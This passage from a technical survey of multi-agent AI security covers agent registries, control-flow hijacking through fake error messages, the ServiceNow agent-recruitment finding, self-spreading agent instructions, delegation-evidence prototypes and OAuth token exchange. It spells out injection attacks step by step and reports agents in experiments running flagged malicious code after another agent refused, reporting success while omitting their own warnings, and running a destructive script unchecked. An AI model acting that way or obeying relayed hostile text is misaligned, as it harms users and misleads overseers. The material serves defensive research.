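SAGA-BFT is the only one of the first three that prevents a false decision, because the honest copies outvote the malicious ones. The copies have to exchange many messages to agree, which reduces throughput. The delay for a single task is less of a problem. In tests with components on three continents, the Provider's overhead rose from 0.32 to 2.45 seconds, while the language models took between 8 and 34 seconds. A company might accept that delay for payments, but a busy Provider would need far more computing capacity.

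SAGA-MON detects an attack shortly after it happens. The monitor matches each request with the database change it should have caused and checks whether the contact policy permitted the Provider's decision. In the experiment, it waited up to 100 milliseconds for a matching change and detected every attack. Operators can then restore the Provider from a clean copy, but they cannot recover data that an agent has already disclosed.

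In SAGA-AUD, an owner might register two agents whose policies forbid contact, and then check that the Provider keeps them apart. If the auditor runs *m* checks every *δ* seconds, the Provider attacks each request with probability *α*, and a check notices an attack with probability *q*, the expected time to detection is

*δ* / (1 − (1 − *αq*)*ᵐ*)

Three perfect checks every 15 seconds would take about 23 seconds on average to detect a Provider that attacks 30% of requests, and more than eight minutes if it attacks only 1%.

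The formula assumes that auditors are as likely to be attacked as everyone else. This was true in Laws and colleagues' experiment because their malicious Provider attacked all users indiscriminately. But a real attacker might want access to one particular agent. The Provider could then treat everyone except the victim honestly, without needing to recognize the auditors. Only checks involving the victim's own agent would be likely to reveal the attack.

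SAGA-HYB divides users and agents among several independent groups of machines. When one of ten groups used SAGA-BFT, the average overhead was 0.63 seconds, about twice that of SAGA. But agents in the protected group would still face the full SAGA-BFT delay.

None of the four designs prevents the theft of email addresses and passwords, because a component can follow every step of the protocol and still copy the data it handles.

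### A third hop

Suppose the accounting firm does not make payments itself. B asks agent C, which belongs to the firm's bank, and C calls the payment tool. The chain now has three hops: A to B, B to C, and C to the tool.

SAGA checks the first two hops separately. B gives A a token, and C gives B a different one. It doesn't check the third hop, which is a tool call, because it governs only contact between agents.

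Suppose an attacker compromises B and changes the order from €400 to €4,000. B's token is still valid, so C accepts the request. The token proves that B may contact C, but it contains nothing about the employee, the supplier or the €400 limit. It also does not show that the accountant, B's own user, allowed B to order payments of this size. The bank could later use the registry to trace the request to the accountant, but the registry has no record of what the employee asked A to do.

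*MAGIQ*, which shares two designers with SAGA, also lets the owner of the agent that makes contact limit which agents it may contact and how many messages it may send. To enforce a limit of *n* messages, the agent starts with a secret value and applies a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, *n* times. The owner signs the final value together with *n*. With each message, the agent reveals the value one step further back, and the recipient checks that hashing it gives the value revealed before it. After *n* messages, the agent has no values left to reveal.

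Avizeh and colleagues prove that the system enforces these limits as long as at least one of the two agents is honest and the Provider follows the protocol. Its cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers. The overhead in a typical task was 0.176 seconds, close to SAGA's, but registering an agent took its owner's computer about 36 seconds.

With *MAGIQ*, C could verify that the accountant had allowed B to send it, say, five messages. But the limits cover messages and time, not euros, so B could still order a false payment with one message. An owner can also sign a total limit for an orchestrator that contacts several agents, but this covers only the agents it contacts directly. The employee's limit on A would therefore not extend to B's request to C, which would belong to a separate session under the accountant's signature.

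## Hostile text relayed by honest agents

To change the €400 order to €4,000, an attacker had to take over agent B. But an attacker can also do serious damage without controlling any agent, by writing text that honest agents pass along. In control-flow hijacking, this text changes which agent the system calls next. It enters through an agent with few permissions, reaches the orchestrator as an ordinary report or error message, and leads the orchestrator to call an agent with more permissions.

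*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced the attack and tested it on three open-source frameworks. The paper assumed that every agent was honest and that the attacker controlled only content the agents might read, such as a web page or an email attachment.

### How a false error message redirects the system

Triedman and colleagues divide the replies an orchestrator receives into data, which is the content itself, and metadata, such as status reports and error messages. The orchestrator relies on metadata to choose its next step. But both arrive as text, so an attacker who writes the data can imitate the metadata.

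Suppose agent A, the employee's orchestrator, can call a reader agent that opens files and a coding agent that runs programs. One of the "invoices" in the inbox comes from an attacker. The attack takes five steps:

1. A asks the reader to open the file.
2. The file contains a harmful program and a fake error message, which claims that the file can only be opened by running it.
3. The reader returns this text to A as the result of its attempt.
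4. A takes the error for a real one and asks the coding agent to run the file.
5. The program gives the attacker control of the computer.

Pairwise checks find nothing wrong with any of these exchanges:

| Exchange | Is the sender genuine? | Is the exchange permitted? | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks the reader to open the file | Yes | Yes, the reader's job is to open files | A stranger wrote the file |
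| The reader replies to A | Yes | Yes | The error message came from the file |
| A asks the coding agent to run the file | Yes | Yes, the coding agent's job is to run programs | The idea came from the attacker |

A SAGA contact policy would normally allow all of this too, because the employee owns all three agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent security, explains that a series of valid exchanges can still be unsafe if a summary or handoff loses information that a later decision needs, such as where a request came from.

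Triedman and colleagues call the agents that relay the attack confused deputies. Hardy's original example was a compiler that used its own permission to write files on behalf of a user. Here the attacker's text gains credibility because the reader relays it, and the attack uses the permissions of A and the coding agent.

The formal definition uses an action trace, which is the ordered list of what the agents do. If agent *Aₙ* processes a hostile document *d′*, a hijacked trace has the form

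*A₁* → … → *Aₙ*(*d′*) → attack trace

Every step up to *d′* serves the user's request, and the attacker chooses every step after it.

### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. They used three of AutoGen's orchestrators. Magentic-One keeps a written record of the task and its progress, Selector chooses the next agent without such a record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a preset order. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

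In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to download a file containing a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers used three styles of fake error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination 10 times. They had modified the code-running agent to record a success instead of running the program.

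| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives averages between 45% and 64% for the five systems, although most are lower than a simple mean of the figures in the row. All four models date from 2024, so these rates do not estimate the risk in current systems.

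When a user openly asked for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the requests and never ran the code. Yet the hijacking attack succeeded against it in at least 58% of trials on every system. A model's refusals in a direct test were therefore a poor guide to how a system built on it would behave. The contrast is weaker for the two Gemini models, which never refused and ran the code about 40% of the time when asked.

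In the experiment by Triedman and colleagues, text disguised as an error worked where three older prompt injection templates almost never did. They conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different kind of attack, but that depends on definitions, since a fake error that a model obeys also fits the broad meaning of prompt injection.

Attacks from a hostile file already on the computer succeeded 67% to 77% of the time on AutoGen, 58% on Crew AI and only 3% on MetaGPT. On AutoGen, a screenshot of the hostile page worked 27% to 36% of the time, although it contained no text that software could read directly. Attacks to steal personal data on Crew AI needed more steps. With GPT-4o in every role, they succeeded in 37% of trials from a local file and 27% from a web page.

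The logs also show agents proceeding after another agent had refused or written warnings. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some and labelled it dangerous, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the warnings. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the program.

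### Results with newer models

Recent tests suggest that newer models resist blatant instructions better but still trust other agents' reports too much. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) studied the widely used coding assistants Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. They measured how often the orchestrator accepted a false answer, not how often it ran a harmful program, so their rates cannot be compared with those from 2025.

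The experiment used a collection of files about 180 fictional facts, with forged records planted among them. Each forgery had two warning signs: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The orchestrator either searched the files itself or sent a cheaper model from the same company to search them and report back. In Claude Code, Opus 5 supervised Haiku 4.5, and in Codex, GPT-5.6-sol supervised GPT-5.6-terra.

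The table shows how many of the 180 facts the system got wrong:

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker agent reports | Equally strong agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note from an expert | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several kinds of forgery together | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false note from an expert | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several kinds of forgery together | 99 | 122 | Not tested |

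Delegation to an equally strong model did almost no harm, so the main problem was the weaker reader. But a strong reader could also be fooled. For 172 facts, Codex's orchestrator, working alone, accepted a forged notice that someone had corrected the earlier record. The paper's title slightly overstates the case, because Haiku 4.5 accepted the combined forgeries for 136 facts when it worked alone and for 75 when it reported to Opus 5.

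Claude Code's logs show part of what went wrong. When Opus 5 opened the forged files itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Haiku 4.5's reports on the combined forgeries mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus 5 accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 runs where the report omitted the warning. It also checked less when it delegated, averaging 3.2 rounds of tool calls instead of 6.3. However, these are correlations, and with the expert's note a missing warning made no clear difference.

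The way a report arrived also affected whether models accepted it. In a simulated system, models accepted the same false text 85% of the time when it came as the result of a delegated task, but 46% of the time when it came as a message from a fellow agent. In another simulation, an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported to an agent that combined results. The combining agent repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, even when it ran on a model that had resisted the attacker when exposed to it directly. When the combining agent also received the original source, it made no errors in 780 trials.

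Simple precautions also helped in a smaller test with agents that searched real files. With the usual setup, the agents gave a false answer in 15 of 40 trials. Requiring the reading agent to quote the original record reduced this to three, and a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to one. The forgeries were not adapted to these defences, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. Every system resisted explicit instructions hidden in the files wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. The forgeries also failed in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with a quick search.

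*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) includes a case closer to the original attack, because it ended in a harmful action. A user asked an orchestrator running on Minimax-M3 to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool whose script contained hidden destructive commands. The orchestrator did not inspect the script and gave the whole job to an agent that the system presented as a top model but that ran on the older Minimax-M2.5. This agent read the script and ran it anyway, in what the script called a safe mode. The orchestrator accepted the report of completion without asking anyone to verify it. This was a single run, so it gives no success rate.

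### Checking whether a step fits the task

One possible defence is to have a model judge whether each proposed step fits the user's task. Control-flow hijacking is well suited to passing this check because the attacker supplies a reason why the step is necessary. The employee wants to see the invoice, and the fake error presents running the file as the only way to open it.

Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, found a similar weakness in the models that choose the steps. They tested LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all with GPT-4o-mini, so their results are better evidence about the design of the frameworks than about current models. The agent was asked to summarize a project report. It also had a tool for reading a secret file, which it did not need for the task.

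Orders to ignore earlier instructions, a fake new task and a claim of special authority failed in all four frameworks. The attack that worked presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. It led agents in three frameworks to open the file, though none revealed its contents in the final answer. Lazer and colleagues did not test a separate model that checks each step, but the same argument could mislead such a checker if it read the same text.

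A more reliable defense is to check whether the source of a request had the authority to make it. In another experiment, Lazer and colleagues hid a request for a protected file in a project summary. The first agent turned the request into a formal handoff, and a second agent with permission to read files opened the file and disclosed its contents. The attack worked in all four frameworks. It failed every time when the system checked whether the first agent had the right to delegate that action and removed the request from the handoff.

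This check works when the agent that relays the request has no authority to make it. But in the invoice attack, A calls the coding agent itself and is allowed to do so. The check would have to establish that the idea for the call came from an untrusted file, which requires labels that follow data from its source.

Before any agent reads outside text, an operator can also decide which sequences of calls to allow. For the invoice task, the system might allow a call to the reader and then a payment, but no call to the coding agent. Ordinary code can enforce this rule even if a fake error misleads the model.

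A preset order of calls is not enough by itself. AutoGen's Round-Robin orchestrator had one, yet Triedman and colleagues' web attack succeeded against it in 60% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. The code-running agent already had a turn in the sequence, so the attacker did not need to add a call. A preset order helps only if it excludes agents that the task does not require. Excluding them makes the system less flexible, because some legitimate tasks need a program to deal with an unexpected error. A preset order also leaves the contents of each call unchecked, so it would not stop a payment to a false account, which follows the same sequence as a payment to the real supplier.

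A tool gate can be a last line of defence. Lazer and colleagues asked a planning agent for remote access to a computer. In all four frameworks they tested, the planner wrote a dangerous command and an agent with permission to run commands accepted it. A filter then recognized the command and blocked it, but filters can only block patterns that their designers anticipated.

### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

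A commercial product showed a similar weakness in 2025. ServiceNow sells software for managing support requests and other internal company work, and its Now Assist feature lets AI agents do some of that work. AppOmni, which sells security software for such systems, found that hostile text in a support ticket could lead one agent to recruit a more powerful one.

Three default settings made this possible. The language models available for Now Assist supported agent discovery, which lets the system find other agents when one cannot finish a task alone. Agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team. New agents were visible to the rest of their team. AppOmni notes that customers often did not realize their agents were grouped this way.

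In the demonstration, a user with few permissions could create tickets but not read other people's. The user hid an instruction in a new ticket to copy a confidential ticket's text into the new one, with help from other agents if necessary. An administrator later asked an agent to categorize the new ticket. That agent's job was only to read and summarize, but the system found a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

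The agents had the administrator's permissions because, by default, Now Assist agents act for whoever starts the conversation. A record of the user and every agent in the chain would have shown that an administrator with access to both tickets had started the task, but not that the instruction came from someone else. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni used the same method to give an ordinary user administrator rights and to send company data out by email.

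ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the problem, agreed that it was not a bug in the AI. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Administrators can change these settings, but a company that did not know about agent discovery had no reason to look for them.

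AppOmni recommends supervised mode for tools that change records or send email, so that a person approves each action. It also recommends dividing agents into teams that each contain only the agents needed for one kind of task. This would have kept the ticket reader away from the agent that could change records. AppOmni also recommends continuous monitoring, which it sells. It gives no success rate for the attack, and MIT's AI Agent Index classifies the finding as research into a risk, not a report of an incident.

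### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A hostile instruction can also tell an agent to pass the instruction on. Triedman and colleagues describe two early experiments with such self-replicating text. Lee and Tiwari (2024) spread the text through a group of cooperating agents. With GPT-4o, it caused harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues (2025) spread similar text through a simulated company email system in which each mailbox had its own AI assistant.

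Later attack designs also make the instruction persist after a conversation ends. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which a message causes an agent to add the instruction to its own configuration file. The framework loads this file at the start of every session, and the model treats its contents as authoritative. The infected agent then includes the instruction in its messages to other agents, which may do the same.

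Filters that look for exact text have difficulty finding an instruction that the model has to reproduce in its own words. But the meaning degrades with each retelling, which limits how far the attack can spread. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the attack to agents built on different frameworks. This version uses files that remain on disk and needs no action by a person.

Authentication does not stop this kind of spread, because each message comes from a genuine agent. A tool gate that required a person's approval for changes to configuration files would address the second stage, but an agent could still pass the instruction on during the session when it received it.

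An October 2026 article in the Russian technology press suggested that such spread was already a practical problem. Its headline translates as "AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through trusted MCP links" (Antipov 2026, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*). The article described hostile instructions that enter one component and continue as ordinary requests from a trusted agent. It also discussed a serious flaw in a Google product.

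The underlying research is by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, gives the attack its name and presents three scenarios in which an attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach functions available through another. Mohiuddin described the pattern again in June in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

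In the draft's four-step scenario, an agent reads a hostile instruction, uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service, and delegates work over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name. The draft reports no test of this scenario and calls it an area for further analysis. It does report tests of a scanner for flaws in MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools, but those tests used purpose-built examples rather than systems in use.

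The flaw in Google's product is real, but it is a different problem, called server-side request forgery. This attack, like the agent-side version in A2ASecBench, makes a server contact an address that it should not. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), traces Google's flaw to software that did not properly control where a request could be redirected.

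*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organizations fixed flaws of this type after Mohiuddin reported them: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that unrelated teams would make the same mistake, and the five fixes support that prediction. Such a flaw could help an attacker with the second of the draft's four steps, but the fixes are not evidence that instructions had spread between agents in any of these organizations.

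## A reimbursement request that passes through four parties

Each SAGA token covers one hop, so the bank's agent could not tell that a compromised agent had raised a payment from €400 to €4,000. In November 2026 Donno and colleagues published tests of a prototype meant to narrow this gap. In their design, evidence of the original permission travels with the request to the last agent in the chain, which checks it before acting.

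The prototype handles a health insurance claim over A2A, using only synthetic data. A client starts the claim with a patient agent, the patient agent passes it to a hospital agent, and the hospital agent sends it to an insurance agent for reimbursement.

### The current caller and inherited authority

The insurance agent receives the request from the hospital agent, so the hospital agent is the current caller. The hospital agent's authority to make the claim is inherited, meaning it comes from further up the chain. The insurance agent needs to know both who sent the request and who authorized it.

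Lotfi and colleagues found that plain A2A identifies only the sender, so a hospital with a valid identity could still invent a claim that no patient had authorized. Because valid evidence of authority does not identify the sender, the prototype uses separate mechanisms to check the caller and the authority.

### Four configurations

Donno and colleagues added the protections one layer at a time, in configurations labelled C0 to C3.

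**C0** is plain A2A with the reimbursement application on top. It serves as the baseline.

**C1** adds a signed caller context, a statement about the current caller that travels inside the message. It uses Secure Passport, an example extension from the A2A project. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can define an extension to the protocol and that an agent lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card. The caller context includes no proof of the caller's inherited authority.

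**C2** adds evidence of that authority. The evidence object contains:

- the authorization details, which are the action, the treatment, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage and the amount;
- a hash of those details, which no longer matches if anyone changes one of them;
- the delegation path, which lists the participants and the scope (the permitted actions) at each hop;
- an authorization nonce, which is a value that the insurance agent accepts only once;
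- a validity period;
- an HMAC, a common type of message authentication code, which the sender computes with a shared secret key called *K*ₐ.

The insurance agent recomputes the hash and the HMAC, compares the path with the one it expects, and checks the nonce and the dates.

**C3** requires the sender to sign each request with its own private key, using the standard signature scheme Ed25519. The signed data include a hash of the request text, a hash of the attached metadata and a second nonce specific to the request. The metadata include the caller context and the authorization evidence, so a thief who moves the evidence to a different request cannot produce the hospital's signature for the new combination.

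### Two replay checks

In a replay attack, an attacker resends a valid message, hoping the recipient will act on it again. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015), an internet standard for signed data, describes a simple defence. The sender puts a unique identifier in the protected part of the message, and the recipient rejects any message whose identifier it has already seen. The identifier must be protected because an attacker could otherwise replace it with a new one.

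The prototype applies this defence twice, with one nonce for the request and another for the authorization. If the insurance agent recorded only request nonces, it would still reject a message that an outsider had captured and sent again. But the hospital could sign a new request with a new nonce and attach the evidence from a claim the insurer had already paid. Every check on the request itself would pass. Also recording the authorization nonce prevents the second payment.

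If every authorization covered exactly one request, the insurance agent would only need to record authorization nonces, because a copied message would repeat one it had already recorded. But a patient might authorize ten physiotherapy sessions at once. The agent would then have to accept the same authorization ten times, and it would need the request nonce to tell the claim for the fourth session from a copy of the claim for the third. The experiment did not cover this case because each authorization in the prototype works only once.

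Separate records also make it easier to recover from failures. If the insurance agent reads a request and crashes before it processes the claim, the hospital can send a new request with the same unused authorization. If a single record covered both the request and the authorization, the insurance agent would have to refuse the retry or risk paying twice.

### Fourteen rejections and one acceptance

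Donno and colleagues tried 15 attack conditions. The table groups five of them in one row because each changes a different field of the authorization details.

| Attack | Configuration | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate the sender | C3 | The signature does not match the claimed sender | Rejected, 100 of 100 |
| Change the request text | C3 | The hash of the text differs | Rejected, 100 of 100 |
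| Change the caller context | C3 | The hash of the metadata differs | Rejected |
| Change the metadata that carries the evidence | C3 | The hash of the metadata differs | Rejected, 100 of 100 |
| Change the action, treatment, beneficiary, coverage or amount | C2 | The hash of the details differs | Rejected, 5 of 5 |
| Add an unauthorized hop | C2 | The path contains an unexpected participant or destination | Rejected |
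| Substitute another destination | C2 | The path does not end at the insurance agent | Rejected |
| Widen the scope | C2 | Nothing, because it does not compare scopes | Accepted, 1 of 1 |
| Send an old request again | C3 | The request nonce is no longer new | Rejected, 100 of 100 |
| Reuse an old authorization | C2 | The authorization nonce is no longer new | Rejected, 100 of 100 |
| Use expired evidence | C2 | The date falls outside the validity period | Rejected |

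Each attack makes the same change every time, so a hash that fails to match once will fail to match again. Running each attack a hundred times is therefore useful for measuring speed but adds little evidence about security.

The researchers also tested each attack against the first configuration that had a relevant protection, and tested some checks on their own without sending a complete request. The 14 rejections show that 14 checks work as designed, but the 93% rejection rate does not measure how many attacks the system would stop in use. None of the 15 conditions belongs to C1, so there is no separate result for the caller context without the later layers.

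### A correct path with a wider scope

In the accepted attack, the researchers added a permission called "approve_reimbursement" to the scope that the patient agent passes to the hospital agent. The program that verifies the path confirmed that it had no unexpected participants and ended at the insurance agent. But the program never compared the hospital's scope with the scope one hop earlier, so it accepted a permission that had appeared in the middle of the chain.

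A correct path shows only that the request went through the right parties. The prototype lacks a check for attenuation. If *Sᵢ* is the set of permitted actions at hop *i*, the verifier would have to confirm for every hop that

*Sᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Sᵢ*

which means that every action permitted at the next hop was already permitted at this one. For a spending limit, the later amount must be no higher than the earlier one. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if a system verifies and enforces this kind of rule at every hop, no agent in the chain can obtain more authority than the first grant contained. The proof works by induction: the first grant does not exceed itself, and no later step adds anything.

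The verifier must check every hop because an agent in the middle may widen a scope, relax a condition or extend an expiry date. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), an individual draft and not an adopted standard, calls a chain that a verifier checks only at its endpoint "a single trust decision with extra steps".

Software can easily compare short labels such as "approve_reimbursement". An instruction like "sort out my hospital bill" would be harder to compare, since it might or might not include permission to accept a partial refund. Surapani and colleagues consider this problem unsettled, because the description of a task's scope must be precise enough for software and still make sense to the user who grants permission.

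Donno and colleagues tested the path verifier in isolation, so the result does not show that an outsider could widen a scope in the complete system. An outsider would have to change the evidence on its way to the insurance agent, and the C3 checks detect such changes. These checks would not stop an agent that can produce valid evidence itself.

### How the hospital raises €120 to €9,000

A separate experiment, which is not among the 15 conditions, gave the attacker exactly that position. The hospital agent is a legitimate participant and holds the shared key *K*ₐ. The attack goes as follows:

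1. The hospital agent receives evidence that authorizes a reimbursement of up to €120.
2. It changes the limit to €9,000.
3. It computes a new hash of the authorization details, so the hash matches the new amount.
4. It computes a new HMAC with *K*ₐ.
5. It signs the request to the insurance agent with its own private key, as it would sign any other request.
6. The insurance agent finds a genuine sender, an unaltered request, the expected path and a valid HMAC, and accepts the claim.

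The 14 attacks that the prototype rejected include a changed amount, but in that test the attacker did not update the protected hash. Here the hospital replaced everything that depended on the amount, and the insurance agent had no independent copy of the original limit to compare with the new one.

The HMAC worked correctly, since it shows only that some holder of *K*ₐ produced the evidence. The researchers therefore describe the result as a limit of the shared-key design, not a failure of the HMAC's integrity check.

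The shared key would also cause a problem in a later dispute. Jones notes that a message authentication code cannot prove to a third party who created a message. The insurer could use the hospital's signature to show that the hospital had sent evidence with a €9,000 limit. But the hospital could reply that it had received that limit from the patient agent, and the HMAC could not prove whether this was true. A signed copy of the patient agent's request to the hospital might settle the dispute, if someone had kept one.

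The test changed only the amount, but the hospital could use the same key to alter other parts of the evidence, such as by naming a different beneficiary or extending the validity period. It could also put a new nonce into an old authorization, which would defeat the check against reuse. That check therefore protects the insurer only if the hospital can copy evidence but not create it.

One remedy is for the party that grants the permission to sign it with a private key that the hospital does not have. The prototype already uses such signatures for requests. With the permission signed, the hospital could no longer edit the €120 limit, but it might still add a wider scope at its own hop. The insurance agent therefore also needs to check for attenuation by comparing the scopes. That check would not be enough without the signature, because a hospital with the shared key could rewrite every scope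 in the path to make them consistent.

Donno and colleagues mention two possible replacements for the shared key: signed statements at each hop, and credentials that an intermediary can narrow but not broaden. Signatures do not help much if one party makes all of them. In the first version of *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording what a human authorized, the issuer signs every hop with its own key. A signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, but not that a particular agent performed it. *HDP* records the permitted scope but does not enforce it.

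### Processing time and message size

The median time for all security processing in C3 was 5.11 milliseconds, and the complete message was 3,870 bytes. The table shows how the overhead grew with each layer. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of runs finished.

| Configuration | Median time | 95th percentile | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, plain A2A | 0.02 ms | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
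| C1, with signed caller context | 1.09 ms | 1.47 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2, with evidence of inherited authority | 3.00 ms | 5.90 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3, with a signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 13.21 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The authorization evidence accounts for almost half of the final message. In C3, verification took a median of 2.80 milliseconds, about twice the 1.41 milliseconds for preparing and signing the message. The times also varied more as layers were added to the prototype, which matters for a service that has to answer within a fixed time limit.

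The prototype rejected attacks quickly, with median times ranging from 0.02 milliseconds for a changed request text to 1.80 milliseconds for a replayed request. These figures do not show which attacks are fastest to detect in general, because the researchers started timing at different points in the verification code for different attacks.

All the measurements come from a local benchmark with a fixed number of hops. They exclude network delay and coordination between machines. They also exclude language model time, since the researchers describe no model in the prototype. *AIP* (2026), a protocol with signed delegation chains, provides a rough comparison. When it was used with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its checks added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, which implies a total of about 2.7 seconds. An extra 5.11 milliseconds would be about 0.2% of that.

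Adding the missing attenuation check would probably not change this conclusion. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on cA2A, a design that checks attenuation over A2A. In that report, verifying a chain took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop. The times come from different machines and software, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

### Conditions outside the experiment

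The insurance agent knows in advance which parties should appear in the path. This suits a claims process that always takes the same route. An orchestrator that chooses its helpers during a task creates a new path each time, so the last agent needs another way to decide whether an unfamiliar participant belongs. The researchers did not test such paths.

They also left out several conditions that affect the replay checks. Two copies of a request might arrive at the same moment, and the insurance agent might look up the nonce for both before recording either. A restart might erase the list of used nonces. A large insurer would run several copies of its agent, and an attacker could send the same authorization to two of them before they had exchanged records. A shared database that records each nonce in a single indivisible step could handle all three cases, but each request would then have to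 wait for the database, which the 5.11 milliseconds do not include.

The experiment does not cover key management, including how agents receive and replace their keys and what happens after a theft. This gap is a particular problem for *K*ₐ. If an attacker steals it, every agent that uses it needs a new one, and the insurer can no longer rely on the HMAC to tell which earlier authorizations were genuine. After a theft of the hospital's private signing key, the other parties can stop accepting that one key.

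Finally, the attacks follow fixed scripts and do not try to mislead a model. Suppose a hospital agent accepted a forged invoice and claimed €110 for a treatment that never took place, under a genuine authorization for up to €120. It would sign the request with its own key and attach the patient's real evidence. The insurance agent would find nothing wrong with the signature, the path or the amount.

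## OAuth tokens that name the user and the agents in between

In the insurance prototype, the hospital could raise a €120 limit to €9,000 because it held the key that protected the evidence. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a user's accounts, keeps such keys away from the agents. A separate service called the authorization server creates and signs the tokens, and the agents only present them.

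### Access tokens

Suppose the employee asks agent A to pay the supplier invoices. A sends the employee's browser to the company's authorization server, where the employee logs in and approves the access. The server gives A an access token, a credential that represents this permission. A attaches the token to its requests and never sees the employee's password.

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of statements called claims. Typical claims identify the issuer, the user, the service that should accept the token, the permitted actions and the expiry time. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the token also identifies the agent that obtained it. These claims are enough when one agent calls one service, but they have no field for a second agent that takes over part of the work.

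### Why agents should not forward their tokens

The simplest way to involve agent B is for A to hand over its token, which B then sends to the payment tool. This works because an ordinary access token is a bearer token. But everyone who receives the token gains all its permissions, and B's request reaches the payment tool under A's name. Kasselman and colleagues note that one token can usually start many transactions. An attacker who finds the token in a log file or a crash report could order a new payment for a larger amount.

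The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids this practice. An agent must request a token for a particular MCP server, and the server must reject tokens intended for any other recipient. To call another service, the server must obtain a separate token and may not pass on the one it received.

Many servers do not require authentication, let alone follow these rules. Zhou and colleagues (2026), cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, examined 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. Over 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 of the OAuth servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw.

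Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an IETF standard from 2023, makes a stolen token harder to use by binding it to a key. A creates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private key. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, A signs a statement containing the service's address, the time and a hash of the token. The service checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce this signature. B cannot produce it either, so A cannot simply forward the token for B to use.

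DPoP does not help if an attacker controls A and can use its private key. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed a similar limit in their system, which binds each token to a workload identity. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The DPoP signature also does not cover the request body, which contains the amount, so encryption has to protect the amount in transit.

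### Token exchange

If B cannot use A's token, it needs its own. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how B can get one:

1. A sends B a request with a token that allows A to call B for the employee.
2. B sends that token to the authorization server as the subject token, which identifies the person the work is for.
3. B adds an actor token, which identifies B itself, and names the payment service as the destination.
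4. The server checks both tokens, decides whether B may act for the employee, and issues a new token.
5. B uses the new token to call the payment service.

The new token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1796472060,
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "scope": "invoices.pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-B",
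    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-A"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three claims are the issuer, the intended service and the expiry time. The subject, "sub", is the employee, and "scope" lists the permitted actions. The outer "act" claim names the current actor, B, and the one nested inside it names the earlier actor, A. If B passed the work to a third agent, the outer "act" claim would name that agent, and B and A would each move one level inward.

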